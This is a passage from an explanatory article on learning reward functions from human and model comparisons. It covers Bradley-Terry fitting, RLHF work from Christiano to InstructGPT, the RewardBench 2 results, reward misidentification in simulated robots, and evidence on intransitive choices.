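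Zhu and colleagues solve this with a pessimistic algorithm. Instead of using the single best fit, it scores each policy by the lowest value the policy gets under any reward function that is still plausible given the data. In the same four-answer problem, the shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. More generally, the method works if the data cover the answers that the best policy would give. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

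The pessimistic algorithm cannot be applied directly to a neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that keeping the policy close to its starting point, as Ouyang and colleagues did with a KL penalty for InstructGPT, has a similar effect because the policy stays near answers the data cover. This is a reasonable motivation for the penalty, but the theorem Zhu and colleagues prove does not cover it.

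They also examine InstructGPT's practice of splitting rankings into pairs. The six pairs from a ranking of four answers are not independent, but splitting still leads to the right reward as data accumulate. Fitting the probability of the whole ranking under the Plackett-Luce model is more precise with large samples.

### When the model is wrong

If judges do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, the fit is a compromise, as it was with the three poems. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, with unlimited data, the best fit minimizes the average KL divergence between the true and fitted choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

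The reward therefore depends on which pairs the researchers chose to show. We can see this with the three poems whose records are all 75–25 in the same order if we keep 40 comparisons each for A–B and B–C and vary only the number for A–C.

| Comparisons of A and C | Fitted rewards of A, B, C | Predicted A over B | Predicted A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.05, 1.03, 0 | 74% | 89% |
| 40 | 1.51, 0.76, 0 | 68% | 82% |
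| 400 | 1.16, 0.58, 0 | 64% | 76% |

The judges behave identically in all three rows. If their preferences run in a circle, how often researchers compare each pair can even determine which option gets the highest reward. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75% of the time. If researchers compare A and B ten times as often as the other pairs, A gets the highest reward. If they instead compare B and C ten times as often, B does.

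This dependence disappears when the Bradley-Terry model holds. With unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, the fit then recovers the true preference probability for every pair in the data, whatever proportion of the comparisons each pair makes up.

Pukdee and colleagues also show that the Bradley-Terry model can hold exactly without any assumption about noise in people's judgement. It does so if, for a given prompt, the chosen and rejected answers come from two independent sources. The reward of an answer is then the logarithm of its probability among chosen answers divided by its probability among rejected ones. An answer three times more probable among the chosen than among the rejected has a reward of log 3, or about 1.10. A developer who generates good and bad answers separately meets this condition. Producing each good answer by editing a bad one breaks it, which Pukdee and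 colleagues treat as a warning that the model may not fit. Such a dataset could still follow the model, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

One experiment used artificial data with 16 items to test the theory. Some choices followed the model, and others were altered to break it without changing the best-fitting reward. With about 131,000 comparisons, the fitted rewards were close to the same target in both cases. The predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the model held and 6.6 points when it did not. Increasing the number of comparisons from about 33,000 to 131,000 reduced the error in the second case by only 0.6 points, and no amount of data would eliminate it.

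Their other results concern how quickly the fitted reward comes to order answers correctly. Large gaps in reward help, because a moderate error doesn't reverse them. What they call connectivity also helps. Connectivity is low when two reward functions can differ on the answers we care about while nearly matching on all the compared pairs.

To try this on real data, Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions and answers. For the test, they treated another reward model's labels as correct.

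| Training data | Average gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Despite its smaller gaps, SHP does better than the two datasets that emphasise safety, which fits the theory. But connectivity alone does not predict the ranking, and four datasets are weak evidence. UltraFeedback also had an advantage because it matched the test.

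### Low loss and correct order

A developer may care less about probabilities than about which answer gets the higher score. Minimizing the loss exactly gives the right order if the Bradley-Terry model holds and the reward model can represent the true reward. Training only gets near the minimum, and Mohri and Zhong ask whether that is enough to order the answers correctly.

A reward model can come close to the lowest achievable loss without ordering answers correctly. Suppose judges always prefer the first of two nearly identical answers, and the largest score gap that any model in the class can produce between them is 0.01. The lowest achievable loss on this pair is then about 0.688. A model that gives every answer the same score has a loss of 0.693, which is within 0.005 of the lowest, but it has not learned which answer is better. With a more similar pair, the largest possible gap can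 be smaller still, and so can the difference in loss. Being close to the lowest achievable loss therefore does not guarantee, in general, that a model orders most pairs correctly.

*Mind the Gap* claims more in its abstract than the theorem shows, namely that the ranking error can stay high even when the loss reaches zero. Any pair in the wrong order has a loss of at least log 2, or 0.69, so with an average loss of 0.07, at most about one pair in ten can be in the wrong order. The theorem also assumes a limit on the gaps the models can produce, so it does not apply to a model whose scores can be multiplied without limit, which is what Mohri and Zhong assume in their result on noise-free data. The practical concern is near-identical answers and models that cannot easily separate them.

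Mohri and Zhong propose adding a margin m to the loss, making it −log σ(d − m), so that training keeps increasing d until the chosen answer is clearly ahead. They use a larger margin for answers that differ more in meaning. In their experiments, which trained language models on comparisons without a separate reward model, this raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 59% to 70% on the most ambiguous fifth of the UltraFeedback test set.

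With a margin in the loss, the fitted reward gap also no longer equals the log-odds of the judges' choices. If judges prefer A to B 75% of the time, the ordinary loss gives a gap of 1.10, which matches those log-odds. With a fixed margin of 1, the loss is smallest at a gap of 1.78, which still ranks A above B but which the Bradley-Terry formula would convert to 86%.

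## How are fitted rewards used to train agents and language models?

Researchers train a system to increase the fitted reward, just as they would train it to increase its score in a video game. A reinforcement learning algorithm only needs a number to increase, so much the same procedure works for simulated robots and chatbots.

### Simulated robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. They hid each task's real score from the agent and used it only to measure the result. A person watched pairs of clips and picked one, called them equal or said they couldn't compare them. The fit counts a tie as half a win for each clip and leaves out pairs the person couldn't compare.

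The person judges whole clips, but the agent needs a reward at every step. The summed reward of the clip connects the two:

P(clip 1 is chosen over clip 2) = σ(R_1 − R_2),

where R is the sum of the rewards of all the steps in a clip. This is the Bradley-Terry model with clips as the items. The sum gives no extra weight to early or late steps, so in the model a person doesn't care when in the clip something good happens.

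Early experiments led the researchers to change the basic fit in several ways. One change was to assume a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which makes the predicted probability 0.9 × σ(R_1 − R_2) + 0.05. The plain formula predicts almost no mistakes when the gap between R_1 and R_2 is large, but people sometimes press the wrong button even when the choice is obvious. The new formula keeps the prediction from rising above 95%.

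The allowance makes the fit much less sensitive to mistaken answers. Suppose the current rewards favor one clip by 5 and the person picks the other. The gradient of the plain loss with respect to each clip's reward has size 0.99. With the allowance, its size is only 0.11, because under this model the answer is probably a mistake. The allowance also slightly changes how the rewards should be read. If people pick one clip 75% of the time, the fitted gap is 1.25, compared with 1.10 under the plain model.

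They also trained an ensemble of three reward networks, each on a different random resample of the comparisons, and averaged their normalized outputs. To choose which clips to show next, the program drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and kept those on which the networks' predictions varied most. This variation was a crude measure of how much information a person's answer would add, and on some tasks using it worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Because comparisons don't determine the reward's additive constant, they shifted and rescaled the learned reward to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before giving it to the agent.

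With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots performed almost as well as agents trained on the real score. The human answers were also compared with those of simulated judges, which always picked the clip with the higher real score. On most tasks, the human answers were between half as useful and equally useful. They were more useful on a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

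Atari was harder. The agents received 5,500 human comparisons per game, and the results varied widely:

- On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 simulated comparisons were enough to match or nearly match training on the real score.
- On Space Invaders and Breakout, agents trained on simulated comparisons improved a lot but never caught up.
- On Q*bert, an agent trained on human comparisons failed to get past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.
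- On Enduro, a driving game, human comparisons beat the real score. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely sees the score rise, but people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking.

The human results come from a single run per task, so small differences between them and the simulated results mean little. The overall finding is more reliable because it held across most of the tasks.

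The method also taught behavior that had no score. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labor at the US minimum wage, while the computing for an Atari run cost about $25, so the price of human judgement was no longer the main obstacle.

When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the reward network had no data on the situations the agent reached later. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training let people rate such behavior lower when it appeared.

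### Summed reward or regret?

Summing a clip's rewards assumes that people judge it only by what happens within it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) argues that people also notice where the clip ends and whether the agent decided well. In its example, one clip ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall, and another shows the car escaping an imminent crash with a scrape. The scrape lowers the second clip's total reward, but the first clip ends before the crash is penalized, so a judge who summed rewards would prefer the first.

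Their alternative is to model judgements by regret, which measures how far the behavior falls short of the best available. Let V(s) be the highest total reward the agent can expect from state s onwards, and let Q(s, a) be the highest it can expect if it first takes action a. The regret of one step is V(s) − Q(s, a), which is zero for the best action and positive for any worse one. The model then says that

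regret of a clip = sum of V(s) − Q(s, a) over its steps,

P(clip 1 is chosen over clip 2) = σ(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1).

If chance plays no part in the task, most of the terms cancel, and the regret of a clip becomes

V(start) − (summed reward + V(end)).

The summed reward is still in the formula, but the value of the final state now counts as well.

An agent starts five steps from the exit of a corridor and gets a reward of −1 for every step until it leaves. One clip shows it walking two steps towards the exit, and another shows it walking two steps away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts a 50-50 split. The first clip ends three steps from the exit and the second ends seven steps from it, which gives regrets of 0 and 4. The regret model therefore predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

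The models also differ in how they account for luck. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble that pays 9 or −10 with equal probability. The gamble averages −0.5, so the safe option is better on average, but a clip may show an agent that gambled and won.

| Comparison | Summed reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Walking to the exit over walking away | 50% | 98% |
| Winning gamble over safe option | 99.99% | 38% |
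| Losing gamble over safe option | 0.005% | 38% |

Under the regret model, the gamble's outcome makes no difference, because the decision is the same whether it wins or loses. If the prize rose from 9 to 11, the gamble would average 0.5 and become the better choice. The regret model would then predict that 62% of judges favor the gamble, even when they watch it lose. A judge who summed rewards and never made mistakes would give the same answers with either prize, even though the better choice has changed.

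To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues built a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. A van earns 50 for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and loses 1 or 2 per step depending on the road surface. Coins and roadblocks change the total slightly. Participants learned these values as sums of money, drove the van, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 participants.

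The regret model predicted the choices better. Its average loss on comparisons held back from the fit was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model typically gave the recorded choice a probability of about 57%, and the summed-reward model about 54%. Both models predict individual choices poorly, but the difference supports the claim that people consider more than the summed reward. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, participants tended to favor the clip that improved the van's position more.

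Fitting rewards with the regret model also took less data. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, its rewards led the van to perform near-optimally more often than the other model's. With about 180 or more, both models' rewards always led to near-optimal performance, though the regret model's still did slightly better.

The results support the part of the theory about end states, but they don't test the part about luck, because nothing in the delivery game happened by chance. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that the instructions and interface affect which they judge. Participants also knew the exact value of everything in the game, which people judging a robot rarely do.

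Regret also has a theoretical advantage. When judges sum rewards over clips of equal length, the additive constant stays unknown, so a step could be worth −1 or +1. The agent in the corridor should leave as quickly as possible if each step is worth −1, but never leave if each is worth +1. Regret changes when the best action changes, so regret-based judgements can distinguish these rewards. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing early endings from their tasks, so that no agent could gain or lose by finishing sooner.

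The regret model is harder to fit, though, because V and Q depend on the reward being learned. In principle, researchers have to solve the whole task again at every step of the fit. Knox and colleagues used an approximation based on a prepared set of policies and tested it on small grids.

For a chatbot, the choice between the regret and summed-reward models often makes no difference. If two clips start in the same state, end the task and involve no chance, they differ in regret by exactly as much as in summed reward. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions if nothing follows them. In a longer conversation or a task with many steps, a judge comparing only the next reply may need to consider how it affects what comes later.

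### Language models from 2019 to 2022

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with 774 million parameters. Reading takes longer than watching a two-second clip, so they asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a text, which spread the effort of reading the beginning over more options. The loss for each judgement was the negative logarithm of

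e^(r_chosen) / (sum of e^r over the four options),

which is Luce's rule from the theory of choice.

Style was easy to teach. In one task, people favoured continuations that were positive and happy. Other people preferred text from a model trained with 5,000 of these judgements to the original model's text 88% of the time, and to text from a model trained on an automatic measure of sentiment 77% of the time. The second result is evidence that human judgements added something the automatic measure lacked.

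Training worked less well for summaries, despite excellent scores. Judges preferred summaries from a model trained with 60,000 judgements to ones written by people 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news articles. But the model mostly copied, and 98% of the sentences in its news summaries came straight from the source. A trivial program that copied the first three sentences of each text did even better with the judges.

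Copying helps accuracy, since a copied sentence is usually true. The researchers checked 30 news summaries by hand and found 29 accurate, compared with 19 of 30 from a model trained only to imitate human summaries. The reward model had fitted the judgements well, but the researchers concluded that the judgements didn't measure what they meant by quality. The instructions told judges to penalize errors and repetition but didn't mention copying, and checking whether a sentence was copied is a fast way to check whether it's accurate.

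Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, therefore put much of their effort into improving the contractors' judgements. They wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often the contractors agreed with the researchers. They also collected judgements in large batches between rounds of training, because Ziegler and colleagues had found it hard to control the quality of judgements collected during training. Each judgement was now a choice between two summaries, which gives the ordinary logistic loss.

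Models trained with the fitted reward wrote summaries of Reddit posts that people preferred to the original posters' own. A model with 1.3 billion parameters won 61% of these comparisons, while a model about ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, won 43%. Length explains part of this success, since the reward-trained models wrote longer summaries. After a correction for length, the reward-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters still won about 65%.

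The reward model was sensitive to some small changes in meaning. When the researchers swapped people's roles in a summary, so that it attributed an action to the wrong person, the reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. It was also biased towards longer summaries. When contractors improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the improved version higher only 63% of the time, compared with 76% for human judges. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the network raised it by about 1.8. Optimizing summaries strongly for the reward model's score eventually made them worse.

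Ouyang and colleagues extended the method in 2022 from summaries to whatever customers asked of OpenAI's models, which was mostly writing, answering questions and brainstorming. Their contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled the pairs and trained on each one separately, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data, because the same answer appeared in as many as eight pairs. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step prevented the overfitting and reduced computation, since the network processed each answer only once.

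| Work | What judges did | Amount of data | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Picked the best of four | 5,000 judgements for style, 60,000 for summaries | 38% to 46% with researchers (25% by chance) |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Picked the better of two | 64,832 comparisons | 77% with researchers (50% by chance) |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Ranked four to nine answers | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts | 73% with one another (50% by chance) |

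The agreement rates indicate roughly how accurate any reward model could be. The InstructGPT reward model correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices of contractors whose judgements it had trained on, and 69.6% of other contractors' choices. Two contractors agree about as often, but a perfect model would do somewhat better because it would always predict the more popular answer, while an individual sometimes picks the other one. If every contractor had the same probability of preferring one answer to another in a given pair, an agreement rate of 73% would put a perfect model's accuracy between 73% and 84%.

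Human judges preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, the untuned model of the same size, 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. The preference for InstructGPT held among contractors who had not supplied any training data. On tasks where the answer should come only from the text provided, InstructGPT made up facts about half as often as GPT-3, 21% of the time against 41%.

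During training, the contractors prioritized helpfulness, even when a user asked for something harmful, but for the final evaluation the researchers told them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness. The fitted reward therefore reflected somewhat different instructions from those used in the final evaluation.

### Judges that write and programs that check

A reward model of this kind returns a number but no reasons. Developers can instead ask a language model to compare the answers and perhaps explain its choice in writing. Researchers call a language model used this way a generative reward model, or a judge. *Sailing by the Stars*, a 2025 survey of reward models, notes that ordinary language models can do this without a special output for the reward. Some tests, such as CriticBench, evaluate the written criticism as well as the choice.

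The judge may also receive a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain. Some tasks need no judge because a program can check the answer directly. The result of such a check is called a verifiable reward.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, used several of these methods to build a test for reward models. They had to establish which answers were good, and their choices show which method suits which task:

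- For precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, programs checked whether each answer complied.
- For factual accuracy, two language models judged each answer separately, and the researchers kept only the answers on which both agreed.
- For mathematics, they compared answers by majority vote and then checked every case by hand.
- For harmful requests, they used rubrics that depended on the type of request, followed by human checks.

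None of these methods would determine which goldfish poem is better. A program can count the lines, and a rubric can include rhyme as a criterion, but a person or a model still has to judge whether the poem is charming. Learned rewards therefore remain useful for open-ended writing, even where developers can check mathematics or code automatically.

According to Malik and colleagues, developers in 2025 still used reward models extensively to train policies, filter training data and choose the best of several answers from a deployed chatbot. Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss, which they describe as the standard formulation. They also note reports that simpler methods often work better for training, including DPO, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

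Rubrics have problems of their own. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) classifies the failures of rubric-based judges on RewardBench 2, with a separate category for mistakes that the rubric didn't cause. It also tests another kind of written guidance, called an evaluation skill, developed on 500 of the benchmark's cases. Here the developers improve the judge by changing its instructions, whereas a scalar reward model would need more comparisons or retraining.

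### Scores on RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 contains 1,865 prompts, most of them questions that people had asked chatbots and that no earlier test had used. For nearly all of them, the reward model must score the one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

Picking the one good answer out of four is harder than ordering a pair. If a reward model ordered each pair correctly 90% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would rank the good answer above all three others only 73% of the time. This partly explains why leading models scored at least 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on the original RewardBench, which used pairs. The new prompts are also more difficult.

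One group of 102 prompts tests whether the gaps between scores make sense. A chatbot asked to name a color of the rainbow could correctly say red or green. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right ones. Otherwise, training would favor always saying red as strongly as it favored being correct.

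The models in the table are either scalar models, which return a number directly, or language models used as judges. The best results in June 2025 came from both kinds.

| Model | Kind | Average | Facts | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Staying on topic | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters) | Scalar | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
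| LMUnit (72 billion) | Judge | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| Malik and colleagues' own model (70 billion) | Scalar | 76.1 | 81.3 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 88.4 | 86.5 | 88.3 |

A scalar model with only 8 billion parameters came first, ahead of general-purpose models from Google and Anthropic. This suggests that a network trained specifically on comparisons can judge answers well at a fraction of the size. Gemini 2.5 Pro was well ahead in mathematics, where it helps to work through the problem before judging the answer. All the models had difficulty with precise instructions, even though a simple program can check whether an answer follows them.

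A two-point lead doesn't establish that scalar models are better in general. Malik and colleagues tried two ways of prompting each language model and reported the better result, which helps the language models a little, and the general-purpose models in the table are from the first half of 2025. The test also measures only accuracy, so it can't show which kind of judge companies rely on in training.

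Researchers were still using the test in June 2026, when *Beyond Rubrics* used it to compare language models as judges. Its scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table because it leaves out the ties, sets aside the 500 cases used to develop the guidance, and asks each judge to choose among the four answers instead of scoring them.

### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

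A reward model's accuracy on a test is useful to a developer only if it leads to a good chatbot. The original test, *RewardBench* (2024), covered chat, reasoning and safety. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) later reported that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after training.

RewardBench 2 does better in this respect. Its scores correlate strongly with how well a reward model picks the best of several finished answers. They are a less reliable guide to reinforcement learning results, which also depend on how well the reward model and the policy match. Performance can drop considerably if the two come from different families of language models. Malik and colleagues therefore advise against simply taking the top-ranked reward model.

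Picking among finished answers only requires the reward model to score text that the chatbot already produces. Reinforcement learning changes what the policy produces, and the reward model may score the new behavior incorrectly. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using simulated robots and more than 52,000 artificial comparisons per task. Because they knew the true reward, they could compare a robot trained on it with one trained on the fitted reward.

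| Task | Accuracy on held-back comparisons | Success with fitted reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the fitted reward gave the failing robot a higher score than the successful one. So the reinforcement learning algorithm had worked, and the fault was in the reward, which had fit patterns that held only in the training clips.

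The feeding robot is the clearest case. In nearly all the clips, the spoon approached the person's mouth from the front, so moving it towards the back of the head brought it closer to the mouth. The fitted reward therefore kept increasing as the spoon moved in that direction, even past the mouth, and the robot carried the food towards the back of the person's head. The held-out comparisons couldn't expose the mistake because they came from the same kind of clip.

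Removing irrelevant measurements from the reward model's input helped a lot in the reaching task, where the robot had learned to fold its arm and spin. This requires the developer to know which measurements are irrelevant, and no list of them exists for text. Tien and colleagues also suggest using data with wider coverage and collecting new comparisons during training. If the data had included even one clip of a spoon behind somebody's head, a judge could have rated it as worse.

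## How well does the logistic model describe the choices people make?

The feeding robot failed because its training data were too narrow. A fitted reward can also go wrong because judges don't choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Clear cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, seem to be rare in people's choices but common when language models act as judges. The model can also fail without a cycle, for example when two options are nearly identical.

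### Do people choose in circles?

The best-known evidence that people's choices can form cycles comes from an experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky in 1969. He asked people to choose between pairs of lotteries from a set of five. The first lottery paid $5.00 with a chance of 7 in 24, and the last paid $4.00 with a chance of 11 in 24. With each step along the set, the prize fell slightly and the chance of winning rose slightly. Someone comparing two neighbouring lotteries might ignore the small difference in chances and take the larger prize. Between the first and last lotteries, the difference in chances is obvious, so the same person might choose the better chance, which completes a cycle. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) gives the general explanation that options have several aspects, and different aspects decide different comparisons.

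Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals in *Transitivity of preferences* (2011). They concluded that unambiguous evidence of cycles was lacking. Cycles are hard to establish because people often answer the same question differently on different occasions. Suppose someone ranks three options in the order A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A another third, and C, A, B the rest. The person has a consistent ranking at every moment, but over many trials A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. According to *Risky decision making*, a mixture of consistent rankings could have produced Tversky's results, and later attempts to replicate his pattern failed.

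Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, read the evidence differently. They fitted a model of how people weigh prizes against chances to six replications of Tversky's task. They found that many people broke even the weak rule that someone who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, should choose A over C at least half the time.

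The Bradley-Terry model fails whether or not a person's ranking is ever cyclic at a single moment, though the distinction matters to psychologists. No Bradley-Terry rewards fit the changeable person above, and several people who disagree can produce the same mix of rankings. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) estimates that about 6% of all possible mixes of rankings of three answers produce a majority cycle. This figure treats every mix as equally likely, so it isn't the rate of cycles among real judges.

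Tversky designed his lotteries to provoke cycles, so his results don't show how often people's preferences between chatbot answers form cycles. More sensitive statistical tests may find cycles that older ones missed. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) develops such tests and reports substantial, previously unrecognized cycles in real datasets.

### Cycles in language models' judgements

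A cycle among single judgements, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, is weak evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. If A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% and A beats C 90%, the model holds exactly, yet one judgement of each pair will form a cycle about 11% of the time. If every judgement is a coin flip, the figure is 25%.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports that language models judging long answers to questions formed cycles at rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. A judge that followed the Bradley-Terry model could produce any of these rates if the answers were close enough in reward.

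Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) ran a better test in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They recorded the probability the judge gave to each answer, rather than a single choice, and averaged it over both orders of presentation. They counted a cycle when these averages favoured A over B, B over C, and C over A. The table shows how often this happened for four sets of three chatbots.

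| Quality gaps between the chatbots | Cycles with GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Cycles with GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| A well ahead of B, B well ahead of C | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| A well ahead of B, B close to C | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| A close to B, B well ahead of C | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| A close to B, B close to C | 8.5% | 20.9% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo formed cycles almost as often as coin flips would. For more than 96% of instructions, it changed its preference in at least one of the three comparisons when the answers swapped places. GPT-4-Turbo was less sensitive to position, but it still formed some cycles on instructions where position made no difference. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the effect of position but increased the number of cycles.

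When Xu and colleagues averaged over all instructions, the cycles among their 20 chatbots disappeared, but smaller departures from the model remained. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, which won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. The Bradley-Terry model therefore predicts that GPT-4-Turbo will also win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. Despite these errors, fitting a Bradley-Terry model to comparisons between all the chatbots produced a ranking with a 96.4% rank correlation with human preferences, compared with 95.0% for the usual method of testing every chatbot against one baseline.

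Those judges are several years old, but *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) found similar problems in seven newer models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models compared every pair from sets of 50 items, judging which joke was funnier, which city was larger, which isotope had the longer half-life, or which person a runaway car should hit. Each pair appeared in both orders and with four wordings.

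The test used strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Chawla and colleagues measured how far the choices fell short of this rule for every set of three items. They compared the average shortfall with those in 1,000 datasets simulated from a judge with one ranking and random noise. The simulated judge's choice probabilities could follow any rising curve, so the test covered Thurstone's model as well as the logistic one.

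Nearly every combination of model and task failed the test, and the failures persisted when the researchers fixed the wording and order. The failures varied widely in size. On the car dilemmas, OLMo 3's average shortfall exceeded the simulated one by about 9 percentage points. On city populations, Qwen 3.6's exceeded it by only 0.02 points, which is statistically detectable but too small to matter in practice.

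Some of the inconsistency came from factual confusion. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes treated Denver, the 19th largest American city, as the third largest in the set and sometimes as the 41st. A mixture of several rankings often predicted held-out comparisons better than a single ranking did, especially for half-lives and the car dilemmas, but the gain was small or absent for jokes and populations. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise could produce much the same patterns as a mixture.

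### Near-duplicates and comparisons of unequal difficulty

The standard example of correlated noise is a commuter who takes a car half the time and a red bus half the time. The bus company then paints half its buses blue. As with the two near-identical poems in couplets, Luce's choice rule wrongly predicts that the other option's share, here the car's, will fall from a half to a third. A commuter who doesn't care about color would still take the car half the time and each color of bus a quarter of the time.

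This problem appears when researchers ask judges to pick the best of several answers, as Ziegler and colleagues did. It doesn't show up in pairwise comparisons, because the choices in each pair split 50-50 and three equal rewards fit them perfectly.

The logistic model can also fail on pairwise comparisons if one bus is slightly better than the other. Suppose a second bus is identical to the first but has free newspapers. Nearly everyone picks the bus with newspapers over the plain one, but the newspapers hardly affect anyone's choice between a bus and a car. If each pair is compared equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives the following predictions.

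| Comparison | Actual choices | Best Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper bus over plain bus | 95% | 80% |
| Newspaper bus over car | 54% | 69% |
| Plain bus over car | 51% | 36% |

The fitted rewards are 1.38 for the newspaper bus, 0.58 for the car and 0 for the plain bus. The fit ranks the car above the plain bus, although people slightly prefer the plain bus. These choices contain no cycle, so a single ranking can match the majority preference in every pair.

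The mistake comes from assuming equal noise in every comparison. Impressions of the two buses rise and fall together, so most of the noise cancels when people compare them, and a tiny difference between them decides the choice. Impressions of a bus and a car vary separately, so a difference of the same size hardly affects the choice. The choice precision λ is therefore much higher for the two buses than for a bus and a car. Thurstone's general law allows for this through correlated impressions, but the standard logistic model uses one λ for every pair.

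Language models often produce near-duplicates. Judges might nearly always prefer an answer to a copy of it with one typo, even if they hardly care about the typo. A reward model could then give the correction a large reward when it should get a small one. The smaller margin that Mohri and Zhong use for answers with similar meanings should help a little, because it pushes their rewards apart less. In their experiments, answers from a model trained this way won 58.5% of direct comparisons. But the logistic part of the loss still treats a 95% preference as a large gap in reward.

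Unequal noise would produce shortfalls like those in Chawla and colleagues' data, but the test can't distinguish unequal noise from a mixture of rankings.

### Careless answers

Christiano and colleagues corrected their fit for careless answers by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. They didn't measure this rate, so it isn't evidence of how often people are careless. Chawla and colleagues estimate the rate from the data when they make the same correction for language models, which sometimes decline to choose and say they are picking at random.

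The table shows what happens if 10% of answers are random but the developer fits the plain logistic model to each pair.

| True gap in reward | Choices of the better item without lapses | Choices of the better item with lapses | Gap from the plain fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 70.8% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 90.7% | 2.28 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 94.8% | 2.90 |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 95.0% | 2.94 |

A fairly low rate of carelessness makes an answer that is 10 units better look almost the same as one that is 6 units better. It also breaks the rule that log-odds add along a chain of comparisons. If A is 3 units above B and B is 3 above C, comparing A with B or B with C gives log-odds of 2.28, but comparing A with C gives 2.90 instead of the sum, 4.56. Developers could measure how often people are careless by including comparisons with an obvious answer, since mistakes on those are probably due to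 carelessness.

### Is the right order enough?

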